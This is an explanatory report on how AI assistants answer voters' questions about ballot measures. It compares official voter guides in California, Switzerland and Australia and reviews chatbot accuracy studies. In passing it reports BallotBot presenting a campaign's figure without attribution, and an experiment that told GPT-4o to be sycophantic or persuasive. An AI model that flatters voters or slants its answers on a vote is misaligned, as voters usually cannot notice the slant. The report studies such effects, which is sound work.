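# How AI assistants should answer questions about pending ballot initiatives and referendums

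## What is a ballot measure, and what do voters ask AI assistants about it?

A ballot measure is a proposal that citizens vote yes or no on. It may amend a constitution, change a statute, allow a government to borrow money, or reject a law that a legislature has just passed. Many US states and cities hold these votes, often on the same day as candidate elections. Voters have long prepared by reading newspapers, endorsements, campaign mail and the official voter guide, a government booklet that explains the measures. Some now also ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. How an assistant should answer depends largely on what a measure is and what the voter wants to know.

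### Three routes to the ballot

Citizens put an *initiative* on the ballot by collecting signatures. One example, California's Proposition 40 of November 2026, proposed a one-time tax of up to 5% on people and trusts with more than $1 billion in covered assets, with 90% of the revenue going to health care, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., Assigns Numbers* (2026). Qualifying for the ballot takes organisation and money. An initiative amending the constitution needed 874,641 valid signatures, or 8% of the votes cast for governor in 2022, according to another notice from the California Secretary of State (2026).

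A legislature can also refer a measure to the voters. In California this takes a two-thirds vote of both houses (Micheli, 2026, *Legislative Measures We May See on the November 2026 Ballot*). The legislature referred Proposition 5 this way. When Californians recall a state officer, voting them out before their term ends, they choose a successor in the same election. Proposition 5 proposed to abolish that successor vote and, if the governor was recalled, to give the office to the lieutenant governor.

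The word *referendum* covers any popular vote on a law or constitutional change, but in US states it often means a vote on whether to keep a law the legislature has passed. Maine calls its version the "people's veto". A successful petition against a law not yet in effect suspends that law until the vote, according to the State of Maine's *Maine Laws Suspended by People's Veto*. Opponents of a law that would have postponed ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference, used this procedure and won in June 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 1, Ranked-Choice Voting Delayed Enactment and Automatic Repeal Referendum*.

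California's ballot of November 2026 carried 14 statewide propositions. Nine were initiatives, the legislature had referred the other five, and there was no referendum.

### How a measure differs from a candidate race

Voters can only vote yes or no on a whole measure, so a voter who likes half of it cannot vote for just that half. A measure's effect can also depend on other measures on the same ballot. Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, exempted its revenue from the state spending limit, while Proposition 41 prohibited new taxes with that kind of exemption. Proposition 42 prohibited new state taxes on the ownership of personal property such as financial assets. Propositions 41 and 42 both applied to taxes approved on the same day, so the news site IVN concluded that Proposition 40 would take effect only if it won more votes than each of them. An answer to "What does Proposition 40 do?"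 that left out 41 and 42 would have misled the voter, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

Ballots also print no party label beside measures, as Burnett and McCubbins (2013) point out in *Gaming Direct Democracy*, so voters lack the most useful shortcut in politics. Someone who has never heard of a candidate for state treasurer can still vote by party. For a measure, the nearest substitute is finding out who supports it, who opposes it and how much they are spending. The campaigns for and against California's 14 propositions spent nearly $1 billion in total, a record for state measures, according to the Turlock Journal's *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (2026).

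In a ballot measure, voters approve or reject a legal text. Some questions about it are easier to answer than questions about a candidate, because the wording is fixed and anyone can check it. But legal text is also hard to read. The Fulcrum's *Ballot measures are good democracy — but only if you can understand them* reports that Ballotpedia ran readability tests on the 36 measures before voters in eight states in 2019 and found 21 too difficult for people who had never attended college.

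A "no" win keeps the status quo, which is the law as it stands without the measure. This gives the "no" side an advantage. The Journalist's Resource summarises two survey experiments by Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz in which it was easier to persuade people to choose "no" than "yes". An assistant that offered one equally good argument for each side might therefore still move more people towards "no".

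A "yes" vote can support keeping a policy or ending it, depending on the measure. California's Proposition 3 proposed to make permanent a set of tax rates on high incomes that voters approved in 2012 and that would otherwise expire in 2031, so people who wanted to keep the tax had to vote "yes". In Maine in 2020, a "yes" on Question 1 would have repealed a law removing religious and philosophical exemptions from vaccination requirements, so people who wanted to keep the law had to vote "no", and 73% of voters did, according to Ballotpedia's *List of Maine ballot measures*. In the 2018 vote in Maine, supporters of ranked-choice voting had to vote "yes" to overturn a law that would have delayed and possibly repealed it. The Maine Legislature's *PUBLIC Law, Chapter 414, LD 534* requires the state to phrase questions so that "yes" favours the initiative or the veto, and to print on the ballot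 what each vote would do.

A "no" vote also doesn't always mean that nothing changes. If a majority votes "no" in a people's veto, a law that has never been in force takes effect. If a majority voted "no" on Proposition 3, the tax rates would fall in 2031. An assistant that explained "no" as "keep things as they are" would have been wrong about both.

### What voters know about measures

When pollsters ask people whether they have heard of a particular measure, between 64 and 75% say yes. Janine Parry, Jay Barth and Craig Burnett suspected that many said so because "yes" felt like the right answer. The University of Arkansas' *Study Finds Majority of Public Is Unfamiliar With Ballot Measures* describes how they checked. In the Arkansas Poll, an annual survey of more than 800 residents, interviewers asked whether people knew of any measures on the coming ballot, then asked those who said yes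 which ones interested them. In 2014, 46% of respondents claimed to know of some, but only 30% could name one of the five. In 2016 the figures were 49.2% and 23%. Fewer than 1% in either year were familiar with every measure. Better-educated and more politically interested people knew more, but were also more likely to claim knowledge they could not back up. Naming a measure from memory is hard, though, and some of those who couldn't would surely have recognised the question on the ballot.

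In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested what voters knew about California's Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to produce half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. On 4 November 2008, student interviewers approached every second voter leaving 13 polling places in San Diego, and 1,002 of the 2,053 they asked agreed to talk. They asked what share of electricity would have to be renewable (the ballot gave the figure), whether the measure limited increases in energy bills, and whether gas and electric companies supported or opposed it. Only 2.4% got all three right, and a strong majority got no more than one.

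Interviewers in San Diego had also asked whether people favoured much more renewable power even if it meant higher rates. About 26% reported a vote that contradicted their answer. Voters who knew the facts, or knew where the utilities stood, were no better at matching their votes to their preferences than voters who knew neither, so more information may not prevent these mismatches. Of those who favoured renewable power, 35.7% voted "no", while 12.5% of those who did not favour it voted "yes". Burnett and colleagues take this as a sign of a "defensive no", a habit of rejecting whatever looks complicated. They concede that some supporters of renewable energy may simply have thought Proposition 7 a bad law, in which case some of the "errors" were sound judgements. The study covers a single measure, and its respondents had college degrees at about twice the rate of the city as a whole.

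Other research is more positive about voters' competence. Binder, in *Confusion, Information and Voting Errors in Initiative Races*, estimates that about 80% of voters vote in line with their preferences, and does not find that confusion pushes people towards "no". Shaun Bowler found few "don't know" answers in surveys on 34 initiatives between 2000 and 2012, according to EVIC's *Can voters make decisions on initiatives*. The Arkansas results are a reason to discount Bowler's finding somewhat, because people who give an opinion may not know what the measure says.

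Voters often vote sensibly on ballot measures they know little about, and it is unclear how much their votes would improve if they knew more. The risk from a slanted answer is easier to see, because a voter who knows neither a measure's text nor its backers has little way to notice the slant.

### Who asks an assistant, and for what

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is a fairly small share, but it amounts to some 20 million people. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

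Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) gives a higher figure. In a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The two figures are compatible, since Caucus AI asked about intentions and recruited all its respondents through online adverts and text messages. The survey also suggests that counting only chatbot users misses much of voters' exposure to AI, since 62% planned to use Google Search, which places AI-written summaries above some of its results.

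Neither survey counted questions about measures separately, so what people ask has to be inferred from evidence about candidates. Among the 427 people in Pew's sample who used chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (margin of error ±5.7 points). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and turned to Claude. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through the races with ChatGPT. Measures give voters another reason to ask, and Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) mentions California's 14 propositions as the amount of research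 that leads people to use these tools.

Applied to a measure, the questions fall into seven types, shown here for Proposition 40.

| Type | Example | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "What does Proposition 40 do?" | The legal text and official summary |
| Consequences | "How much money would the tax raise?" | Forecasts, often uncertain or disputed |
| Backers | "Who is paying for the Yes campaign?" | Spending disclosures and endorsements |
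| Claim check | "An ad says none of this money can go to education. Is that true?" | The text, plus evidence on the point |
| Arguments | "What is the best case on each side?" | What supporters and opponents argue |
| Vote advice | "How should I vote?" | All of the above, and the voter's own values |
| Advocacy | "Write me a case for yes." | The side the user has picked |

It is easy to confuse what a ballot measure says with its predicted effects. The official estimate for Proposition 40 was that the tax would "probably" bring in tens of billions of dollars over several years, and that the state would then likely lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year in income tax. A summary that says only that the tax would bring in tens of billions presents a forecast as a fact and omits the likely loss of income tax.

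Vote advice and advocacy can both produce one-sided text. A user who asks for a case for "yes" has chosen the side and knows what kind of text to expect, while a user who asks how to vote is handing part of the choice to the assistant. One conversation can include several types of request, since a voter who starts by asking what a measure does may end by asking how to vote on it.

### Where an assistant's answer comes from

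The developer of an AI assistant first trains a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then trains it further to give answers that human raters or other models judge to be good. The training text covers ballot measures only up to the date when it ends. California assigned its 2026 proposition numbers only on 29 June, and it reuses numbers. Proposition 4 was about abortions for minors in 2008 and about public money for election campaigns in 2026, so a model working from training alone can easily describe the wrong one. The developer also supplies a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. These instructions can state today's date, for example, or have the model refer voters to election offices.

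The remaining component is retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The documents may come from a live web search or from a fixed collection. Wahl.Chat, a German tool covered in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), used both to answer questions about parties, not ballot measures, in the 2025 federal election. It drew on the parties' programmes and current material from the web. Retrieval can fix outdated knowledge, but somebody still has to choose the documents, and Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how their commercial models pick sources. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher disclose their choice. Their chatbot answers questions about California's propositions from the state's official voter guide, so it inherits whatever balance or slant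 that guide has.

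## How do official voter guides try to stay neutral?

Official voter guides in California, Switzerland and Australia differ in what they explain and whose arguments they print. In California, officials with a duty of impartiality explain the measure, and the campaigns argue for and against it. The Swiss government explains the measure, prints its opponents' case and recommends a vote. In Australia, members of parliament write one essay for each side, and voters get very little neutral explanation.

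### California: impartial officials and signed arguments

California's Attorney General, an elected politician, writes each measure's title and summary in no more than 100 words. The Legislative Analyst, who heads a nonpartisan office that advises the legislature on budgets, estimates what the measure would cost or raise. The summary has to include that estimate, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). The Attorney General then condenses the title and summary into a label of at most 75 words, which voters see on the ballot. Supporters and opponents contribute signed arguments, and each side can rebut the other. The 2024 guide was 144 pages long, with four or five pages for each proposition.

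*CA Elec Code Section 9051*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires California's Attorney General to give a "true and impartial" statement of a measure's purpose, in language that neither argues for a side nor is likely to create prejudice. The Attorney General must also invite public comment. Voters who still object can sue during an inspection period before the guide is printed, but a judge may order a change only on "clear and convincing proof" that the text is false, misleading or violates the election code.

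A dispute over Proposition 5 of 2024 (unrelated to the 2026 measure of the same number) shows how much room this leaves the Attorney General. The proposition would have let local governments borrow for housing and infrastructure with the approval of 55% of voters instead of the existing two-thirds. Attorney General Rob Bonta mentioned the two-thirds rule in the summary, but in the label he wrote only that the measure allowed such bonds "with 55% vote". Jon Coupal and the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, an anti-tax group, sued, arguing that people who read only the label would miss the measure's main purpose, which was to lower the threshold. The trial judge agreed, found that the missing words would fit within the limit, and ordered Bonta to add them.

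Twelve days after Coupal sued, the California Court of Appeal reversed that order in *Bonta v. The Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024). The court found the label accurate. It reasoned that the word "allows", followed by a warning about more borrowing and higher property taxes, made clear that the measure relaxed the rules, and that anyone who wanted the comparison could find it in the summary. It also held that the Attorney General has considerable latitude, especially in a label, and that Coupal had produced no evidence that voters would be misled.

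The ruling settles what is lawful, but voters need more than that. Someone who reads "55%" without the current figure can't tell how large the change is. An assistant has no 75-word limit, so it can always state the current rule alongside the proposed one.

Sometimes the law changes while a measure is pending, and the title changes with it. Supporters of California's Proposition 8 gathered signatures under the title "Limit on Marriage". In May 2008 the state Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, and Attorney General Jerry Brown retitled the measure "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". The supporters sued over the new title and lost. Brown's title was accurate, but it also presented a "yes" vote as taking something away from people.

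*When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), a survey experiment by Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, found that changing the ballot wording had a sizeable effect on support for a measure. The effect was much smaller when respondents also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. A voter who asks an assistant for one sentence on what a measure does is in a similar position to the respondents who saw no endorsements. Adding who supports and who opposes the measure would be an easy way to limit the influence of the assistant's wording.

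In *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off* (2011), Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey compared state ballot measures from 1997 to 2007 and found that more voters left a question blank when its text was harder to read.

California's guide reaches most voters, but many of them don't read much of it. In Ash and colleagues' chatbot experiment, 89% of the 1,463 Californians surveyed said they had received it. Of these, 54% usually or always read it, 29% read only a few pages, and 44% found it clear. Only 28% of the sample listed official documents among their sources of information, while 64% listed social media. The sample came from the survey company Prolific and was 80% highly educated, so voters at large may well read less of the guide and find it less clear.

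Nobody checks the signed arguments for accuracy before they appear, and the guide includes a notice of this. A judge can remove a false sentence, but only if someone sues in time and meets the same standard of proof. Otherwise the main check is the other side's rebuttal, which works only if the opponents notice the error and use some of their limited space to address it. As another check, Oregon has tried having a panel of ordinary citizens study a measure and write a page of the guide.

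### Switzerland: an explanation from a government that takes sides

Switzerland's national government, the Federal Council, sends voters a booklet before each federal vote. The booklets are thorough enough that Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, could give them to nine language models and ask the models to vote. The *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976, translation from droit-bilingue.ch) requires the government to inform voters completely, objectively, transparently and proportionately, and bars it from recommending a vote that diverges from parliament's position.

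The Swiss Federal Council's *Votation populaire du 28 février 2016* (2016) is a typical booklet. One of its four measures was an initiative against the "marriage penalty", the extra tax that some couples pay because they are married. The ten pages on it begin with the ballot question, the recommendation to vote "no" and the vote count in each chamber of parliament. A one-page summary follows, then four pages of detail, the legal text, one page of arguments by the committee behind the initiative, and two pages by the government and parliament. The Federal Council at first supported the initiative but could not recommend a "yes" after parliament rejected it, and the summary describes this change.

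In Switzerland, an initiative's committee supplies its own arguments, but the government can amend or reject statements that are defamatory, "blatantly false" or too long, according to droit-bilingue.ch. The initiative's own title also appears on the ballot, though the Federal Chancellery, the government's administrative office, can amend it if it breaks legal requirements (International IDEA's *Who decides the final ballot text*). As a result, a 2016 ballot question contained the slogan "No to the penalisation of marriage".

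This is a different idea of neutrality from California's. Readers know which side the government is on and can allow for that when they read its explanation, and the opponents get a page of their own. This only works if the government keeps its opinion out of the explanatory pages, which it did not always do in 2016. Another measure on that ballot would have made deportation automatic for foreigners who committed certain crimes. In the pages headed "The proposal in detail", which came before either side's arguments, the Federal Council argued for a "no" vote in subheadings that translate as "Parliament bypassed" and "A text in contradiction with fundamental rights".

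The opponents' page can mislead too. The marriage initiative would have defined marriage in the constitution as a union of a man and a woman. The committee did not mention this on its page of arguments, so readers had to learn it from the government's pages.

Even the neutral passages can result from bargaining. Bernet (2026), in *Kriegsmaterialgesetz sorgte für Debatte um Abstimmungsbüchlein*, describes internal documents that record how two government departments compromised on the booklet's wording about the War Material Act.

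### Australia: a Yes case and a No case

In an Australian referendum on changing the constitution, the members of parliament who voted for the change can write a Yes case of up to 2,000 words, and those who voted against it can write a No case of the same length. The Australian Electoral Commission mails both cases to every household with the proposed changes to the constitution's text. The commission has no power to edit the cases or check their facts, so the guide is neutral only in that it gives both sides equal space.

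In October 2023 Australians voted on the Voice, a proposed body to advise parliament and government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. About 60% voted "no". The No case included the slogan "If you don't know, vote no" and quoted the constitutional lawyer Greg Craven calling the proposal "fatally flawed". Craven had criticised the wording but supported the Voice, and he objected to appearing in the No case. The commission could not remove the quotation.

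Two essays can also leave out people who hold a third view. Lidia Thorpe, an Aboriginal senator, opposed the Voice because she thought it would be powerless and wanted a treaty first. The official No case warned that the Voice would be legally risky and divisive. A voter who wanted the strongest reasons for "no" needed both arguments, which are nearly opposite. Sometimes one essay is missing. No member of parliament voted against the 1967 amendment on Aboriginal Australians, so voters received only a Yes case.

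An assistant that gives one argument for and one against follows the Australian design and shares these weaknesses. For example, making the two arguments equal in length does not correct a misused quotation.

### How a wrong number undid a Swiss vote

The most serious known failure of a voter guide was in its factual section. In the Swiss booklet, the Federal Council wrote that "some 80,000" two-earner married couples and many retired couples paid more federal tax than unmarried couples in the same position. It estimated that ending this would reduce revenue by about 1.2 billion francs a year under one method of taxation and by 1.2 to 2.3 billion under another. On 28 February 2016, voters rejected the initiative by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, or 50.8%. Most cantons accepted it, but a constitutional amendment also needs a majority of voters.

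On 15 June 2018 the government corrected the number of two-earner couples to about 454,000, because the tax administration had left out couples with children. Three days later Claude Béglé, a voter in the canton of Vaud, filed a complaint asking for the vote to be annulled, and voters in other cantons also complained. The statute gives voters only three days to challenge a federal vote and has no procedure for faults that come to light later. But *Direct Democracy in Switzerland* (Tschentscher, Gutmann and Ruchti, 2019) explains that the Federal Supreme Court had already derived from the constitution a right to a late challenge when massive irregularities emerge afterwards.

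The government replied that 80,000 had always been an estimate, and that the new figure came from newer data and a different method. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court did not accept this as an excuse in *1C_338/2018* (2019), and pointed out that nobody had told voters the number was an estimate. Words like "some" and "about" suggest rounding to the nearest ten thousand, and no reader would take them to allow for a fivefold error. The booklet also gave a number for working couples but wrote only "many" for retired ones, which made the number look firm. The judges said the government should have stated that the estimate was unreliable or left the number out.

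The figure was also old, since it was based on data from 2001, and a 2009 evaluation had already suggested about 100,000 couples. The government argued that an update would have made reform proposals harder to compare and given a false impression of precision. The court answered that voters in 2016 were not comparing reform proposals, and that a short clarification would have prevented the false impression. Swissvotes, a University of Bern project, cites a newspaper report that officials had estimated 140,000 before the vote and withheld the estimate to avoid unsettling people.

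The error also distorted the comparison between costs and benefits, because the revenue estimate included couples with children and the figure of 80,000 did not. Voters therefore weighed the full cost of the reform against a fraction of the people it would help. Opponents could present the initiative as an expensive favour to a small group, and politicians and newspapers repeated the figure throughout the campaign.

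It is impossible to know whether the right figure would have changed the result. The government cited a survey taken after the vote in which the definition of marriage was the most important reason for voting "no". The judges replied that nobody could establish which argument had persuaded each voter, and that some people may have voted "no" because they thought so few couples were affected. With a gap of about 55,000 votes, they considered a different result possible. They also gave weight to the initiative's failure, because no law had come into force and an annulment would therefore not upset anyone who had relied on one.

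On 10 April 2019 the court annulled the vote, the first time it had annulled a federal vote. One judge called it "downright shocking" that the government had never corrected or qualified the figure, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being*. Swiss citizens never voted on the initiative again, because the committee withdrew it in February 2020. The court accepted the withdrawal in *147 I 206* (2020). Tschentscher and colleagues had predicted that the committee would not want a second vote, because another campaign would reopen the argument about same-sex marriage.

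Voters can't count on a court to annul a misinformed vote. blue News' *Federal Court declares higher retirement age for women valid* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the same court unanimously refused to annul a 2022 vote that had raised women's retirement age, on the ground that nobody could foresee all the consequences. A critical commentary, NZZ's *AHV-Abstimmung vor dem Bundesgericht* (2024), describes judges who faulted the government's statements in the booklet and then said they could do nothing about it. A misinformed "no" seems easier to undo than a misinformed "yes", because a "yes" usually changes the law and people start to rely on it.

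The marriage figure was one of several lapses. *Bei diesen Abstimmungen publizierte der Bund «irreführende» Zahlen* (Helfenberger, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Swiss federal auditors had examined official forecasts for several votes and judged them inadequate. Complaints about the booklets also continue. On 4 December 2026 the court declined to hear one from the Social Democrats about the War Material Act (Manser, 2026, *Kriegsmaterial*). Swiss voters cannot challenge the booklet's text directly, so they have to show that the information available to the public as a whole was too poor for people to form a sound opinion.

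### Where informing ends and campaigning begins

The Swiss government may recommend how to vote, but public bodies in California work under a stricter rule, set by the California Supreme Court in *Stanson v. Mott* (1976). A taxpayer had sued the director of the state's parks department for spending public money to promote a bond measure for parks. The court held that a public agency may give the public a fair presentation of the facts, but may not pay for a campaign on a ballot measure unless the legislature has clearly authorised it. In borderline cases judges look at the "style, tenor and timing" of a publication, so a factually accurate leaflet can still count as campaigning if, for instance, it lists only benefits and arrives just before the vote.

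European practice is more permissive. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, says in its *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2007) that the question must be clear and must not suggest an answer. Authorities must give voters the proposal's text in good time, along with either an explanatory report or balanced material from both sides. They may openly support or oppose the proposal, so the Swiss recommendation is allowed, but they may not campaign in an excessive, one-sided way or spend public money on campaigning. The code is guidance and does not bind states.

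Both documents are about governments, but part of their reasoning also applies to AI assistants, since an official guide and a popular assistant can each reach a very large number of voters with the same slant. However, a government spends money from taxpayers on both sides of a measure and has a stake in staying in power. These reasons for restricting it don't apply in the same way to a private company.

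The test in *Stanson* is more useful to an assistant's designers than its rule. A developer who checked only for false statements would miss an answer that is accurate but reads like a campaign leaflet because of what it puts first or how warmly it describes one side.

### What an assistant can copy

Much of what these guides do well comes from how they arrange information, and an assistant can do the same. It can separate a measure's legal effect from forecasts and arguments, as California does, and attribute each argument to the people who make it. It can explain the current law next to the proposed change, which Bonta's label did not do. It can also apply the Swiss judgment to numbers by giving their source and date and labeling estimates as estimates.

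Attributing a figure to its source does not make it accurate. An assistant that relied on the 2016 booklet would have repeated the figure of 80,000, and even a careful one could not have known that the data were from 2001, because the government had not said so. But if it had written "the Federal Council, which recommends a 'no' vote, puts the number at about 80,000", the voter would at least have known whose figure it was. California's printer needs 55 working days to produce and mail the state's guide, so the text is fixed long before the election, but an assistant could give a corrected figure the day it came out.

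Other safeguards depend on institutions. In California, campaigners sign their arguments, so voters can consider who signed when they judge an argument, but no identifiable person takes responsibility for what an assistant writes. The Swiss recommendation comes from a government that answers to parliament and voters, and an assistant that copied the practice would have no comparable mandate. California's inspection period works because the text is final and everyone can read the same copy before it goes out. An assistant writes its answers on request, in private, and may word them differently for the next person.

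The Swiss complaint succeeded because the government had sent the same sentence to every voter, and Béglé could quote it in court two years later. If an assistant had given the wrong number in thousands of separate conversations, few of the voters would have had reason to compare answers, and no court would have had a text to examine.

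## Do voters learn more from a chatbot than from the official guide, and how often is it wrong?

The best evidence on how well chatbots inform voters compared with official guides comes from BallotBot, a chatbot that Ash and colleagues based on California's voter guide. Its users answered difficult questions about measures more accurately than people who had the guide in front of them, but remembered no more a week later. The evidence on general assistants is weaker because researchers have mostly tested ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors on voting procedures and news rather than ballot measures.

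### BallotBot against the guide

In October 2024, Ash and colleagues randomly assigned each of 1,463 Californians to one of three measures on that November's ballot. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let cities and counties expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half of the participants got the official guide's pages on their measure, and the other half got a chatbot that answered from the same pages. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024 that is far weaker than today's leading assistants.

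Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with the guide or the chatbot open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, such as what the current minimum wage is, and their answers were in the guide's first page or two. Three were in-depth, such as what fraction of Californians live in communities that already have rent control, and required people to read further. The answer options did not repeat the guide's wording, so searching for a phrase helped little.

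| Outcome | Guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Time spent on a question of the participant's own | 25 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Opened the guide or chatbot for another measure | 7% | 12% |
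| Correct answers a week later, without either source | 66% | 66% |

BallotBot cut errors on in-depth questions by more than half, from 24.3% to 10.6%. It did not improve accuracy on basic questions and made people slightly slower, presumably because typing a question takes longer than glancing at the top of a page.

BallotBot users were also about half as likely to give a wrong answer to an in-depth question and be highly certain of it. Ash and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped people judge their own performance. However, wrong answers also fell by about half, which would produce the same drop even if people were as sure of themselves as before.

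The quiz measured how well participants could look up answers more than what they learned. About a third of the 6,805 queries to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in. When 1,169 of the participants took a similar quiz a week later, with neither BallotBot nor the official guide available, the two groups scored the same. Help with looking things up is still valuable to a voter who fills in a ballot with a phone at hand.

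The evidence that BallotBot made voters more curious is mixed. Before the quiz, participants wrote down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. BallotBot users later spent 80% longer than guide users looking for those answers but were no more likely to find them, and some of the extra time must have been spent typing and waiting. More BallotBot users than guide users opened their source for another measure, which is more encouraging, although some may have been curious about the chatbot rather than the measure. In the following week, the two groups were about equally likely to return to their source.

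About one in seven participants went back to BallotBot or the guide. Those who returned to BallotBot scored 9 percentage points higher on the later quiz than other BallotBot users. Those who returned to the guide didn't score clearly higher than other guide users, but an AI model rated their explanations of how they meant to vote 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Participants chose whether to return, and those who returned to BallotBot were older and more often Democrats than the rest of their group, so these differences may reflect who returned rather than what the chatbot or guide taught them.

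One result suggests that the chatbot helped less-informed voters in particular. Ash and colleagues asked participants how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question. Among those who knew little about their measure beforehand and had seen their quiz score, guide users wanted 47 cents and BallotBot users wanted about 6 cents less. There was no such difference among those who had not seen their score.

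Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but their study was too small to rule out a large effect on the vote. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely to report voting "yes" on Proposition 32, 8.6 points more likely on Proposition 33 (rent control) and 9 points more likely on Proposition 36 (criminal penalties). Each estimate is based on 218 to 262 voters and has a margin of error of 11 to 13 points, so the results are consistent with no effect, but also with a 20-point shift towards "yes" on Proposition 33 or 36.

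### When a chatbot repeats one side's case

BallotBot answered only from the official guide, so it also drew on the campaign arguments printed there. Ash and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user asked what Proposition 32 was about. BallotBot replied that the measure was designed to help about 2 million Californians who earned less than $18 an hour, many of them heads of households with children. It did not mention that the minimum wage was then $16, and it attributed the 2 million figure to supporters only in its next answer.

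The user then asked whether lawmakers had considered job losses. BallotBot replied that lawmakers and analysts had, but it cited only an analysis by the Legislative Analyst, who advises lawmakers and is not one of them. BallotBot had the right document but misattributed its findings. The analyst expected the number of jobs to change by less than a quarter of 1%, in either direction.

The quiz has a similar flaw. One of the 12 questions on Proposition 32 asked how the minimum wage affects small businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The answer key marks as correct the claim that a higher wage benefits local economies through more spending and jobs, and as wrong the claim that it hurts small businesses by raising their costs. Supporters make the first claim and opponents make the second, but a measure's legal text contains neither. A participant could earn 20 cents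 by accepting one campaign's forecast as fact. Most of the other questions have answers that both sides would accept, so the main result probably holds, but a test of accuracy on ballot measures needs an answer key that separates a measure's provisions from predictions about its effects.

### Comparisons with other sources

During the 2024 campaign, a team led from Stanford University tested a chatbot that answered from the data of Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections. Some of the 2,474 eligible voters in the study, from California and Texas, used the chatbot, while a comparison group used whatever source they preferred. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, chatbot users rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party and a closer match between their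 policy preferences and their chosen candidates. There is no equivalent of that last result for ballot measures. The abstract of *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports how participants rated the information. Such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because voters who asked a question probably didn't know the right answer already.

People seem to learn about as much from a chatbot as from an internet search. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a search engine and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral. Before and after, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics.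 Research strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average and search users 19.8. Both groups also moved slightly towards progressive views, to the same extent.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic (telling users what they appear to want to hear). The instructions made no detectable difference to what participants learned. The conversations were short and the topics familiar, so the result may not hold for an obscure measure on which a voter has no prior view.

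In two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) similarly found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but in most respects did no better than people who used Google.

BallotBot may therefore have beaten the guide mainly because a long document is hard to search. Voters who use ChatGPT instead of Google would probably see a smaller gain, or none. How voters use the tool also seems to matter. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), an analysis of 397 political conversations with a chatbot, concludes that users' engagement and their confidence in their own political understanding matter more for learning than the chatbot's explanations.

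### How often general assistants are wrong

General assistants answer election questions better than they did two years ago. In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60% of those from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Three studies from 2026 report lower error rates, ranging from zero to more than a third of answers.

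The most informative of them is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, ISD asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, with web search on, and collected 2,400 responses. Fifteen of the questions were ordinary ones about how to vote. The other five were leading questions based on false or disputed claims, which the models rejected about 90% of the time.

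Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but had an omission that could cause a voter to make a mistake, such as a missing deadline. The remaining 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%.

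Spanish speakers got worse answers from every model. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. Omissions account for nearly two-thirds of the drop from English. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so readers couldn't tell from the length that anything was missing.

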